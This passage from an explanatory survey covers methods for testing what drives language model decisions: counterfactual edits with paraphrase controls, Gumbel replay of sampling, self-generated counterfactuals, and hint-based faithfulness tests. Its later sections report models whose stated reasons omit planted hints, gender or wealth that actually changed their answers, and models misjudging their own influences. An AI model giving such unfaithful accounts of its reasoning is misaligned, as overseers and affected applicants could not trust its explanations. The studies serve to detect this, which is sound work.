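Flip rate and divergence both ignore direction. If changing an applicant's gender made refusal more likely for half the files and less likely for the other half, both measures could be high even though the model favoured neither gender. To measure direction, Yang and colleagues fit a regression. They set d_i to +1 if the edit to text i changes a man to a woman and −1 if it changes a woman to a man. Then they fit

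Δ_i = β · d_i + ε_i

where Δ_i is the log-odds for the edited text minus the log-odds for a control version of the same text, and ε_i is whatever the gender change does not explain. Because d_i is always +1 or −1, the best-fitting β is simply the average of d_i · Δ_i. Changes in opposite directions cancel, and a consistent preference remains.

KL, JSD and the regression all need probabilities for a short, fixed set of answers, so when the output is a long letter, the investigator has to count how often the decision changes instead.

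### Every edit also changes the wording

In *Compared to What?* (May 2026), Yang and colleagues argue that a difference in output after such an edit does not show that the chosen factor caused it, although these experiments are usually interpreted that way. Changing a patient's gender in a text requires changing words, and language models also respond to changes of wording that preserve the meaning. An edit is therefore what epidemiologists call a compound treatment, because it changes the factor and the wording together.

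An investigator can also change the same fact in more than one way, for example by replacing "he" with "she" throughout a medical history or by adding the line "patient gender: female". If the model responds differently to the two versions, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Prompts routinely violate the assumption, known in causal inference as treatment variation irrelevance, that all versions of a treatment have the same effect.

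Yang and colleagues' solution resembles a placebo. Alongside the edit of interest, they make a control edit that keeps the meaning, and ask whether the edit of interest changes the output more. They construct the control as follows:

1. Count the tokens that the edit of interest inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the length of the original prompt.
2. Ask another language model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens.
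3. Measure the share it actually changed, report this back to GPT-5.2 and let it try again, up to 50 times, until it is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. If no attempt comes close enough, use the nearest one that does not exceed the target.

In one case, the gender edit changed a single token, so the paraphrase did too, turning "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache".

The paraphrase has to change as much text as the edit it is compared with, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A one-word edit would seem to have little effect compared with a full rewrite, even if the word was important.

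Every prompt now has two divergences from the original, one for the edit of interest and one for the paraphrase. The test subtracts them:

D_i = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average D_i is above zero by more than chance would explain. Pairing matters because some prompts are unstable under any edit, and the subtraction removes much of that variation. A flip rate is one number for a whole dataset, so they use a bootstrap instead. They draw prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recompute both flip rates, and do this 1,000 times or more to see how much the gap varies.

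### Gender and medical diagnoses

Yang and colleagues first applied the method to MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender was clinically irrelevant and swapped all the gendered words. An eight-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, or about 137. As a control, they paraphrased one sentence instead, which changed 14.1% of the answers, or about 130. The difference of seven answers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the average JSDs were similarly close, at 0.101 for the gender swap and 0.096 for the paraphrase. Without the control, the effect of the gender swap would have looked like serious gender bias.

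The result was different for a larger model with 70 billion parameters, which changed 7.4% of its answers (about 68) after the gender swap and 6.0% (about 55) after the paraphrase. The difference between the two edits was statistically significant for both flip rate (p = 0.038) and JSD (p = 0.016). So the larger model was more stable overall, but gender seemed to have a slight effect beyond that of the change in wording.

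Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a benchmark whose paper had reported that gender and writing style affected language models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. The data contain 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits swap the gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", and add colourful language such as exclamations. Yang and colleagues ran two Llama 3.1 models and used five measures, adding two that quantify the association between answers before and after the edit.

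Of the 120 tests, 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests, all involving colourful language and the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrase. Neither gender edit flipped significantly more answers than the paraphrase on any question, for either model.

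The paraphrase control matched the style edits less well than the gender edits. It came within half a point of its target for 196 of the 200 gender edits, but for only 43 of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, as the style edits usually did. In the other cases, it changed too little. A control that is too mild makes the edit of interest look more influential, so this mismatch cannot explain the failures to find an effect, but it may exaggerate the result for colourful language. When Yang and colleagues used an even milder control, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment," both styles appeared to have large effects.

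### Gender and occupations

To test whether the method rejected nearly every effect just because it was too strict, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in the same patient descriptions and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far more than with the paraphrase, so the method can detect a strong effect.

It also detected a weak effect in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models classified each of 4,472 people as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 for both models, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. The effect was in the expected direction and far too consistent to be chance.

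Yet hardly any answers changed. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. It can still decide borderline cases. If the model considered someone equally likely to be a professor or a nurse, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. On a set of only 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer detected the bias in the smaller model, while JSD and the regression still did.

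### What a failure to beat the control means

A factor can affect the model's output even if editing it has no detectably larger effect than a paraphrase used as a control. This can happen in several ways.

One limitation is a lack of data. In the MedQA test, the gap of 0.8 percentage points had a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, judging from its p-value. The results are therefore compatible with a gender change flipping three more answers per hundred than a paraphrase does, a difference that would matter to a hospital. The MedPerturb tests had only 100 cases each.

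The control can also be too strong. A paraphrase of a medical history may accidentally make the patient sound more reliable or a symptom more urgent. The model's output should then change, but that change raises the baseline that the effect of changing the patient's gender must exceed.

The choice of measure also affects what the comparison can show. Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval, a benchmark for discrimination in decisions about people. Changing the person in 70 scenarios from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average for the larger Llama model. None of the 14 demographic changes tested, including this one, differed significantly in effect from paraphrasing. However, this test used only measures that ignore direction. On such measures, a paraphrase that raised the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowered them by 1 in the rest would appear to have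 about as large an effect as a change of race that raised them by 1 in every scenario, although only the change of race would show a preference for one group. The result shows that changing race did not affect the model's answers more than rewording did, which is weaker than showing that the model treated the groups equally.

Redundancy is another possibility. Under model OR, clearing only the missed payments would fail to beat any control.

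A paraphrase control is useful for diagnosing the model, rather than for judging a particular decision. If changing an applicant's gender turns a refusal into an approval, that is a problem for the applicant even if rewording the file would have done the same. But a model that reacts to any rewording needs to become more stable in general, and removing a gender bias would not fix it.

### Two runs of the same prompt can differ

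A language model's output usually depends on random sampling as well as on the prompt. Suppose a model rejects an application with probability 0.8. Two independent runs on the same application will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An investigator who ran the original and edited versions of each application once could therefore measure a flip rate of 32% for an edit that had no effect.

If the answer is a single token and its probability is available, the investigator doesn't need to sample. If the model reasons first, the probability of the answer depends on randomly sampled reasoning, so the investigator has to run each version many times and compare averages. Ten runs per version are not enough for a single file, because with a refusal probability of 0.8, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.18.

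Yang and colleagues measured this noise for MedPerturb by collecting ten answers to every version of every question. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed changes larger than repeated sampling could explain. In only two of those 14 did the edit have a larger effect than the paraphrase on any measure. The two tests use different statistics, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, averaging over runs does not remove the need for a control edit.

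### Replaying the same random draws

Instead of averaging out the randomness, an investigator can hold it fixed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use a standard way of sampling, the Gumbel-max construction, that separates the model's calculation from its luck:

1. For every token v in the vocabulary, draw a random number U_v from the Gumbel distribution. One way is to pick r evenly between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln r).
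2. Add it to the token's logit, ℓ_v + U_v, and output the token with the largest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.
3. Draw a new set of numbers for each position in the text, and save them all.
4. Make the change, compute the new logits, and add the saved numbers instead of drawing new ones.

In the loan decision, suppose the logits of "refuse" and "approve" are 4.0 and 2.5, and clearing the missed payments lowers the logit of "refuse" to 3.0. Adding random numbers of 0.2 and 1.4 gives totals of 4.2 and 3.9, so the model refuses. With the same random numbers, the totals for the edited file are 3.2 and 3.9, so the model approves. If the random numbers had been 0.9 and 0.3, the model would have refused both times.

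The probability of refusal here falls from 0.82 to 0.62. With the random numbers held fixed, the two runs disagree in 20% of cases, which equals the fall in probability. With new numbers for each run, they disagree in 42%. The average effect is the same either way, but in this example fixing the numbers reduces the number of runs needed for a given precision by about 59%. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found reductions of up to 75% when shared random numbers were used to compare different models rather than different prompts.

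If nobody saved the random numbers used to sample the text, Ravfogel and colleagues draw a set that would have produced it. At each position, they first draw the observed token's total (its logit plus its random number) from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k). They then draw every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the observed token's total, so that the observed token always has the highest total. Subtracting the logits leaves the random numbers. Many sets fit the same text, so repeated draws give a range of counterfactual texts.

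Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to changes in the model itself. They edited GPT2-XL so it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and many changed unrelated details.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a method for changing the prompt or words the model has already written. They store the state of the random number generator at every position, because if the model continues from an edited draft with only the same random seed, the random numbers no longer line up with their original positions.

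In one test, researchers had Llama 3 8B invent 114 people with census details, changed each person's sex, and replayed the rest of the description. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Comparing the median incomes of the invented men and women would have missed this, because they were identical. The sample is small and the test had no paraphrase control, which matters because even trivial changes altered the model's output. Changing a heroine's name from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve, for example, left the next sentence intact but changed the story's ending.

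Replaying the original run's random draws on the changed prompt can produce different texts under different sampling procedures, even if each procedure gives every token the correct probability. The choice of procedure does not change the average effect, but a claim that a particular applicant would have been approved depends on it. Replaying also matches draws to tokens by position, so once the two texts differ in length, a number drawn for one sentence in the original affects the choice of words in a different sentence of the new text.

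Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that the same token can have different meanings in the original and edited prompts. In their example, a player meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the edited prompt, the player meets a lion and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the random numbers favours "2" again, although a cautious player would choose something else. Pona and colleagues sort the options by meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carry over that category instead of the token. This method needs only samples from the model, but the result depends on the categories chosen.

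The technique also has uses outside explanation. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the random numbers behind a student's text and reuses them with a different target score in the prompt, to produce a similar text that is better or worse. An adjustable weight controls how closely the new text follows the original.

### Effects of whole concepts

An auditor often wants to know about a concept, such as work experience, across thousands of texts that express it in different words. For one text x, the effect of a concept is

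f(x′) − f(x)

where x′ is the text as it would read with a different value of the concept. Averaging over many texts gives the concept's average effect. The difficulty is that x′ does not exist, so somebody has to write it.

For *CEBaB* (2022), people edited short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts, for example turning a complaint about the atmosphere into praise. Researchers used the resulting pairs to measure the effect of each change on a model's output, then compared these effects with the estimates of explanation methods. Many popular methods did no better than a simple baseline. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat and colleagues replaced the human editors with a language model, which they told to change one concept and leave related concepts alone. They also proposed matching, an alternative that needs less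 computation. It searches a collection of existing texts for one that is similar to the original but has the other value of the concept.

A language model used to edit a text may change more than the investigator asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. They used GPT-4o to rewrite texts and found that it nearly always corrected typos as well. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. The score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the opening vowel had lowered it. But when GPT-4o rewrote the result to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole improvement had come from the corrected spelling.

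The second rewrite is their proposed correction. Rather than comparing the original with a rewrite, they compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, so that both texts have been through the editor:

effect = R(rewritten to have the feature) − R(rewritten not to have it)

Here R is the reward model's score. Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, as it should. Several reward models' preference for long answers, a well-known complaint, was much smaller when measured with the corrected method than in a simple comparison of long and short answers.

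The correction works if the editor's extra changes are the same in both directions and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first condition could easily fail for a loan file. An editor might make the applicant sound organised when it writes "has never missed a payment" and careless when it adds missed payments, and rewriting twice would not remove that difference.

### Should anything else change with the fact?

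Even with perfect editing, we need to know which other facts to leave unchanged. Suppose an applicant missed payments because they lost their job. If they had kept it, their income would be higher and they would probably have paid on time. Model OR still refuses the applicant if only the income changes, but approves them if the payment record changes too. Changing only the income shows how the model uses that field, while changing both shows how keeping the job would have affected the decision.

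In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around the broad question. They specify which concepts influence which others. In their data on job applications, gender affects a candidate's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a text from the concepts' values, an invented persona and a template taken from real texts. To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. They set GPT-4o to always choose the most probable token, which removes the random draws.

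Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five models and three datasets: job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about violence at work. On the restaurant reviews, asking a language model to edit the text had been more accurate than matching, but on these datasets it was less accurate. It ranked pairs of concept changes correctly by effect 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the best matching method did so 74% of the time. They suggest that the language model did well on the restaurant reviews because it is good at imitating the small edits people made to them, and those edits were the standard.

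This explanation is plausible, but the new benchmark is also biased. The matching methods choose from texts made by the same generator as the correct answers, and the best method also uses a model trained on such texts. Outside the benchmark, nobody has such a collection or knows the true connections between the concepts. The regenerated texts also differ in both wording and content, so the reference effects come from compound treatments too.

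The same problem affects their finding that GPT-4o responded only weakly to demographic details. Changing an applicant's age moved the model's rating by 0.36 on their scale, compared with a true effect of 0.91 in the data, and they attribute the weak response to training against bias. The scale adds up changes in any direction, so some of the 0.36 may come from the new wording, and the response to age itself may be even weaker.

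## Asking the model what would have changed its answer

An investigator who edits prompts has to guess which facts to change, and a real loan file contains dozens. A quicker method is to ask the model, after it refuses an application, to revise the file so that it would have decided "approve". The revised file is called a self-generated counterfactual. Getting one requires only the model's text output, and an applicant can act on the result.

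To check a self-generated counterfactual, the investigator gives the revised file to the model in a new conversation and sees what it decides. The counterfactual is valid if the decision changes, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it. Testing for minimality requires some measure of the distance between two files.

### What a correct answer would reveal about the loan models

Both loan models refuse the applicant (1, 1), who has missed payments and no income. Distance here is the number of facts that change.

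| Revised file | Facts changed | Model AND | Model OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, no income (0, 1) | 1 | Valid and minimal | Invalid |
| Missed payments, has income (1, 0) | 1 | Valid and minimal | Invalid |
| Clean record, has income (0, 0) | 2 | Valid, not minimal | Valid and minimal |

A correct minimal counterfactual changes one fact for model AND and two for model OR, so it distinguishes two models that integrated gradients score alike. Validity alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because both models approve (0, 0). An applicant who gets that answer from model AND may spend a year fixing two problems when fixing one would have been enough. It is worse if model OR answers (0, 1), because the applicant then clears the missed payments, applies again and is refused again.

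A correct answer can be incomplete. Under AND there are two minimal counterfactuals, and a model that gives only one leaves out an option that the applicant might find easier.

### Three datasets small enough to map completely

To find out whether a counterfactual is minimal, an investigator needs the model's decision on every closer alternative, which is hopeless for ordinary text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made it possible by using tables with only two to four features and listing every combination of values:

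- Income: does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 combinations)
- House prices: does a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600)
- Heart disease: does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936)

They turned each row into a short text and recorded the model's prediction for each one. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. The predictions didn't have to be correct, because the counterfactuals were meant to explain the model. For each row, they then asked the model for a revision that would have reversed its prediction, and looked up the prediction for the revised row.

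They measured distance by Gower's formula, which expresses the change in each of the p features as a share of that feature's range and takes the average:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ_k |z_k − z′_k| / range_k

One extra bedroom, on a scale from 1 to 5, is a quarter of the range, which gives a distance of 0.06 when averaged over four features. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original minus the distance from the original to the nearest row that would have reversed the prediction. A minimal counterfactual has an excess distance of 0.

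The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each got two versions of the request. One simply asked for a revision that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision and explained Gower's formula. These are averages over the seven models:

| Dataset | Request | Valid | Excess distance | Exactly minimal |
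|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Simple | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Simple | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Simple | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

With the simple request, the models nearly always changed the prediction, but they made larger changes than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it returned the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. A user learns from this only that the model expects very large houses to be expensive. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction. No model found an exactly minimal counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

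The small excess distances in the second setting are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the valid counterfactuals, and a small edit is most likely to succeed when the original is already close to the decision boundary.

The pattern held when Mayne and colleagues reworded the request in 20 ways and used three other measures of distance. They ran those checks only on Llama 3.3 70B and house prices. They expect models to do worse on realistic inputs with more features. That seems likely for minimality, because the number of possible revisions grows quickly with the number of features.

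### Models that reject their own counterfactuals

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested validity on more varied text. It used seven open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six datasets, including DiscrimEval, a discrimination benchmark with scenarios such as loan decisions.

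On DiscrimEval, five of the seven models gave the intended answer for 84% to 90% of their own counterfactuals and contradicted themselves on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B gave the intended answer for 33%. On census records, where the models again had to predict income, this share ranged from 6% to 100% among the six models that reliably produced counterfactuals. In the Llama family, larger models did better on every dataset, but this did not hold in the other two families with models of different sizes.

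Validity was lowest, between 0% and 13%, on school mathematics problems, which the models had to revise so that the answer became a particular number. In one example, Llama had to change a problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and Llama answered 26. The models had to give the final number without writing out their working, so these scores probably reflect poor mental arithmetic as much as poor self-explanation.

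All these figures come from new conversations. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tested the revised inputs in the original conversation, with the first answer and the request for a counterfactual still in view:

| Dataset and model | New conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Census income, Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 99% |
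| DiscrimEval, Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% |
| DiscrimEval, Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 67% |

In the mathematics problems, the target answer is already in the conversation, so the model can repeat it without solving anything. The fall on DiscrimEval is harder to explain. The model may be sticking to its first decision, but a fall of 13 points across 70 scenarios is also only about nine decisions. Either way, a user who asks "And would you approve this one?" in the same chat is not testing how the model would treat a new application.

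### Larger models change their answers more reliably

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reported a stronger effect of model size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, all released by 2024, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model's counterfactuals reversed its own prediction in 4% of cases, and the largest's did so in 89%. Across the whole experiment, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to this rate.

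The large models' high flip rates are compatible with the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found, because the models may have overshot the boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits, but they measured how much of the original text survived, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word but may go far past the boundary.

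The researchers also asked the model to list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. The largest Qwen model then made smaller edits to film reviews, and these overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked, which made the explanations more plausible. But the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%, so the explanations were less faithful.

### No access to the boundary, or no attempt to check it

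A model might fail at this task because it cannot predict its own decisions, or because it makes no attempt to. Mayne and colleagues first tested two simpler explanations. The task would be impossible if the model's decision boundary were unstable, but 91.4% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals for income stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the original question. Difficulty with Gower's formula might explain some failures of the weaker models, which picked the nearest of four rows only 58% to 72% of the time, but not those of o3, which always picked correctly.

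They then read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning texts on house prices. The texts discussed the housing market, for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. None mentioned what the model itself would predict for the revised house, which suggests that it made no attempt to check.

However, making the model try hardly helped. Mayne and colleagues gave the same model a six-step plan in which it proposed a revision, predicted its own answer, adjusted the revision and repeated this for at least five candidates. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose. Many of the model's predictions of its own answers seemed to be wrong, although nobody measured how many.

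That measurement would help distinguish the two explanations. An investigator could choose files on both sides of the boundary, ask the model what it would decide for each, and compare its predictions with its actual decisions. Accurate predictions would suggest that the problem is a poor search, while inaccurate ones would suggest a lack of knowledge. Comparing the model's predictions with those of a second model given the same information would show whether the first has special access to its own workings or only a good general idea of how such models behave.

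Several studies from 2026 come close to this test, though they ask about a given edit or situation instead of requesting the nearest counterfactual. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had eleven leading models answer questions to which the user had added a suggested answer, and state whether they had relied on the suggestion. The researchers checked these statements by removing the suggestion and sampling four new answers. Nine models acknowledged at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also claimed to have relied on 23% of those that had made no difference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case, was 0.66, the highest of the eleven, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

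Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. When a model saw the exact test items, its predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.24. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behaviour just as well, at 0.28. This fits the housing-market reasoning, which used general knowledge in place of self-knowledge.

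Training can improve these predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on the measured effects of many prompt edits, and both became better at predicting the effects of new ones. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about themselves and about the other, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The improvement apparently came from the data, which another model could learn from equally well.

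Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found evidence in the other direction. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how an earlier version of itself responded to cues in the prompt. They penalised changes in its behaviour, but it still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task, although it had been trained only on explanations of the old behaviour. The explanations must therefore have depended on something about the current model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also offers some evidence from models without such training, reporting that a model's explanations of itself help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do.

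So the failures probably have both causes. The DeepSeek model did not predict its own behavior until it was prompted to, and its predictions were then poor. Training may supply part of the missing knowledge, but none of these studies shows that a trained model can find the smallest change to an input that would change its decision.

### Checking the counterfactual from outside

One reply is that the model doesn't need to represent its own decision boundary accurately if another method chooses the words to change and checks the result. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) builds two methods on this idea. An earlier method prompted the language model to list the important words, but Llama 3 8B listed words that were not in the text for 64.5% of news articles. The first *FitCF* method, ZeroCF, instead takes the words from attribution scores and includes them in the prompt for a counterfactual.

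The second method, FitCF, adds worked examples:

1. Group the texts in a dataset by similarity and pick typical ones from each group.
2. Use ZeroCF to write a counterfactual for each.
3. Discard those that fail to change a classifier's label.
4. Show the language model the remaining pairs, along with the important words of the new text, and ask for a counterfactual.

Wang and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and two that score words by altering the input, LIME and SHAP. For Qwen2.5-72B on news topics, ZeroCF changed the model's answer in 17% to 25% of cases, depending on the attribution method. FitCF did better:

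| Attribution method | Flip rate | Flip rate without step 3 | Flip rate with half the examples | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 77% | 34% | 14% | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 42% | 41% | 16% | 0.33 |
| LIME | 45% | 43% | 18% | 0.35 |
| SHAP | 39% | 34% | 14% | 0.34 |

Edit size is the number of word changes divided by the length of the original text. The one high flip rate came with nearly as many changes as the text had words, so the trade-off between validity and minimality appears here too. The number of examples mattered more than the verification. On film reviews, where changing the answer is easier, all four versions had flip rates above 94%.

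A more basic problem with using these counterfactuals to explain the language model is that both the attribution scores and the check in step 3 come from BERT, a much smaller model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned for each task. The words identified as important are therefore those that matter to BERT. The check also covers only the worked examples, so FitCF can still return a final counterfactual that would fail it.

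A bank or an auditor can check the final counterfactual by running it through the model that made the decision. This takes one run, or several if the model first reasons with random sampling. The check shows whether the counterfactual is valid, but not whether it is minimal. Suppose a file has ten yes-or-no facts and the model offers a valid revision that changes three. To prove that no smaller revision would change the decision, the auditor has to test all 10 single changes and all 45 pairs.

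A test that needs fewer runs is to undo each change in turn and check whether the model still approves the application. This detects unnecessary changes, but it can't rule out a smaller revision that uses different facts. If both loan models give (0, 0) as their counterfactual, the auditor restores one problem at a time. Model AND still approves both files, so either change alone would have been enough, while model OR refuses both. Two extra runs therefore distinguish the models even though their counterfactuals were identical.

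## Checking a model's stated reasons against changed prompts

Applicants are more likely to get a reason, such as "We refused your application because you have missed payments," than a revised file. The model may write this reason before its decision, in its chain of thought, or afterwards, when someone asks for it. Either way, the reason implies that changing the payment record should affect the decision and that changing a fact the explanation leaves out should not. An investigator can test this by changing something that influences the decision and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They can also give the explanation to an observer and see whether it helps them predict the model's decisions on changed files.

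### Planting a hint

To tell whether an explanation leaves something out, an investigator has to know what influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this by adding an influence to the prompt themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe the method in a summary of their 2026 research. The investigator adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation is unfaithful.

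Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025 and found that these models often used hints without crediting them. Some answers switch to the hinted option by chance, so their score includes a correction:

score = min(1, m / (α·n))

Here n is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option, m is the number of those whose explanations mention the hint, and α corrects for switches that happen by chance. If the hint caused 80 of 100 switches, α is 0.8, and 40 mentions give a score of 0.50. Hint tests also need control edits, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer.

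*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.23 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.12. When the models were told to ignore any opinion the user had expressed and to decide on the evidence alone, the scores fell to 0.02 and 0, respectively. Where the hint still influenced an answer despite the instruction, the model's stated reasons almost never acknowledged that influence.

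How often a model's explanation mentions a hint that changed its answer depends heavily on the kind of hint. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) asked models to explain such answers. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the hint in 54% of cases when it was someone's opinion, in 14% when it was hidden in a piece of grading code, and never when it was in the question's metadata, though there were only 50 cases of each kind. Llama 3.1 8B's explanations credited the hint in 21% of cases when it came from a Stanford professor and in 2% when it came from a taxi driver.

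A test that counts only how often a model admits a hint's influence would reward a model that blames the hint every time. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 other models' verdicts on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The user had added an opinion in each case, but it had changed only half of the verdicts. Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion. It would have scored 100% on the changed verdicts alone, even though its explanations did not distinguish them from the unchanged ones. Balanced accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues used in their test of suggested answers, avoids this problem.

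Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that hint tests no longer work on the best models, because those models have learned to ignore the cues. Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the eleven leading models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2026 still changed some answers to match a user's suggestion. A more lasting limitation is that a hint test covers only the planted influence. A model could admit to following the professor and still hide that it considered the applicant's gender.

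### Comparing stated influences with measured ones

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a test for influences on a model's answers that researchers had not deliberately added to the prompt. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the candidate who was now a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

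Their method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as each person's age or wealth.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model being tested answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. The second model records which concepts each explanation names as an influence.

The causal effect of a concept C is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the changed versions and the answers to the original question x:

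CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the probability that an explanation names C as an influence, averaged over the original and changed versions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

F(x) = corr(CE, EE)

A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. A negative score means they tend to cite the concepts that have the least effect.

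One prompt described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The rich man was checking the oven, and the other man was asking for help with measuring. The question was who is generally incompetent, and the models almost always answered "undetermined".

| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o | Mentioned by GPT-4o | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Mentioned by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
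| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

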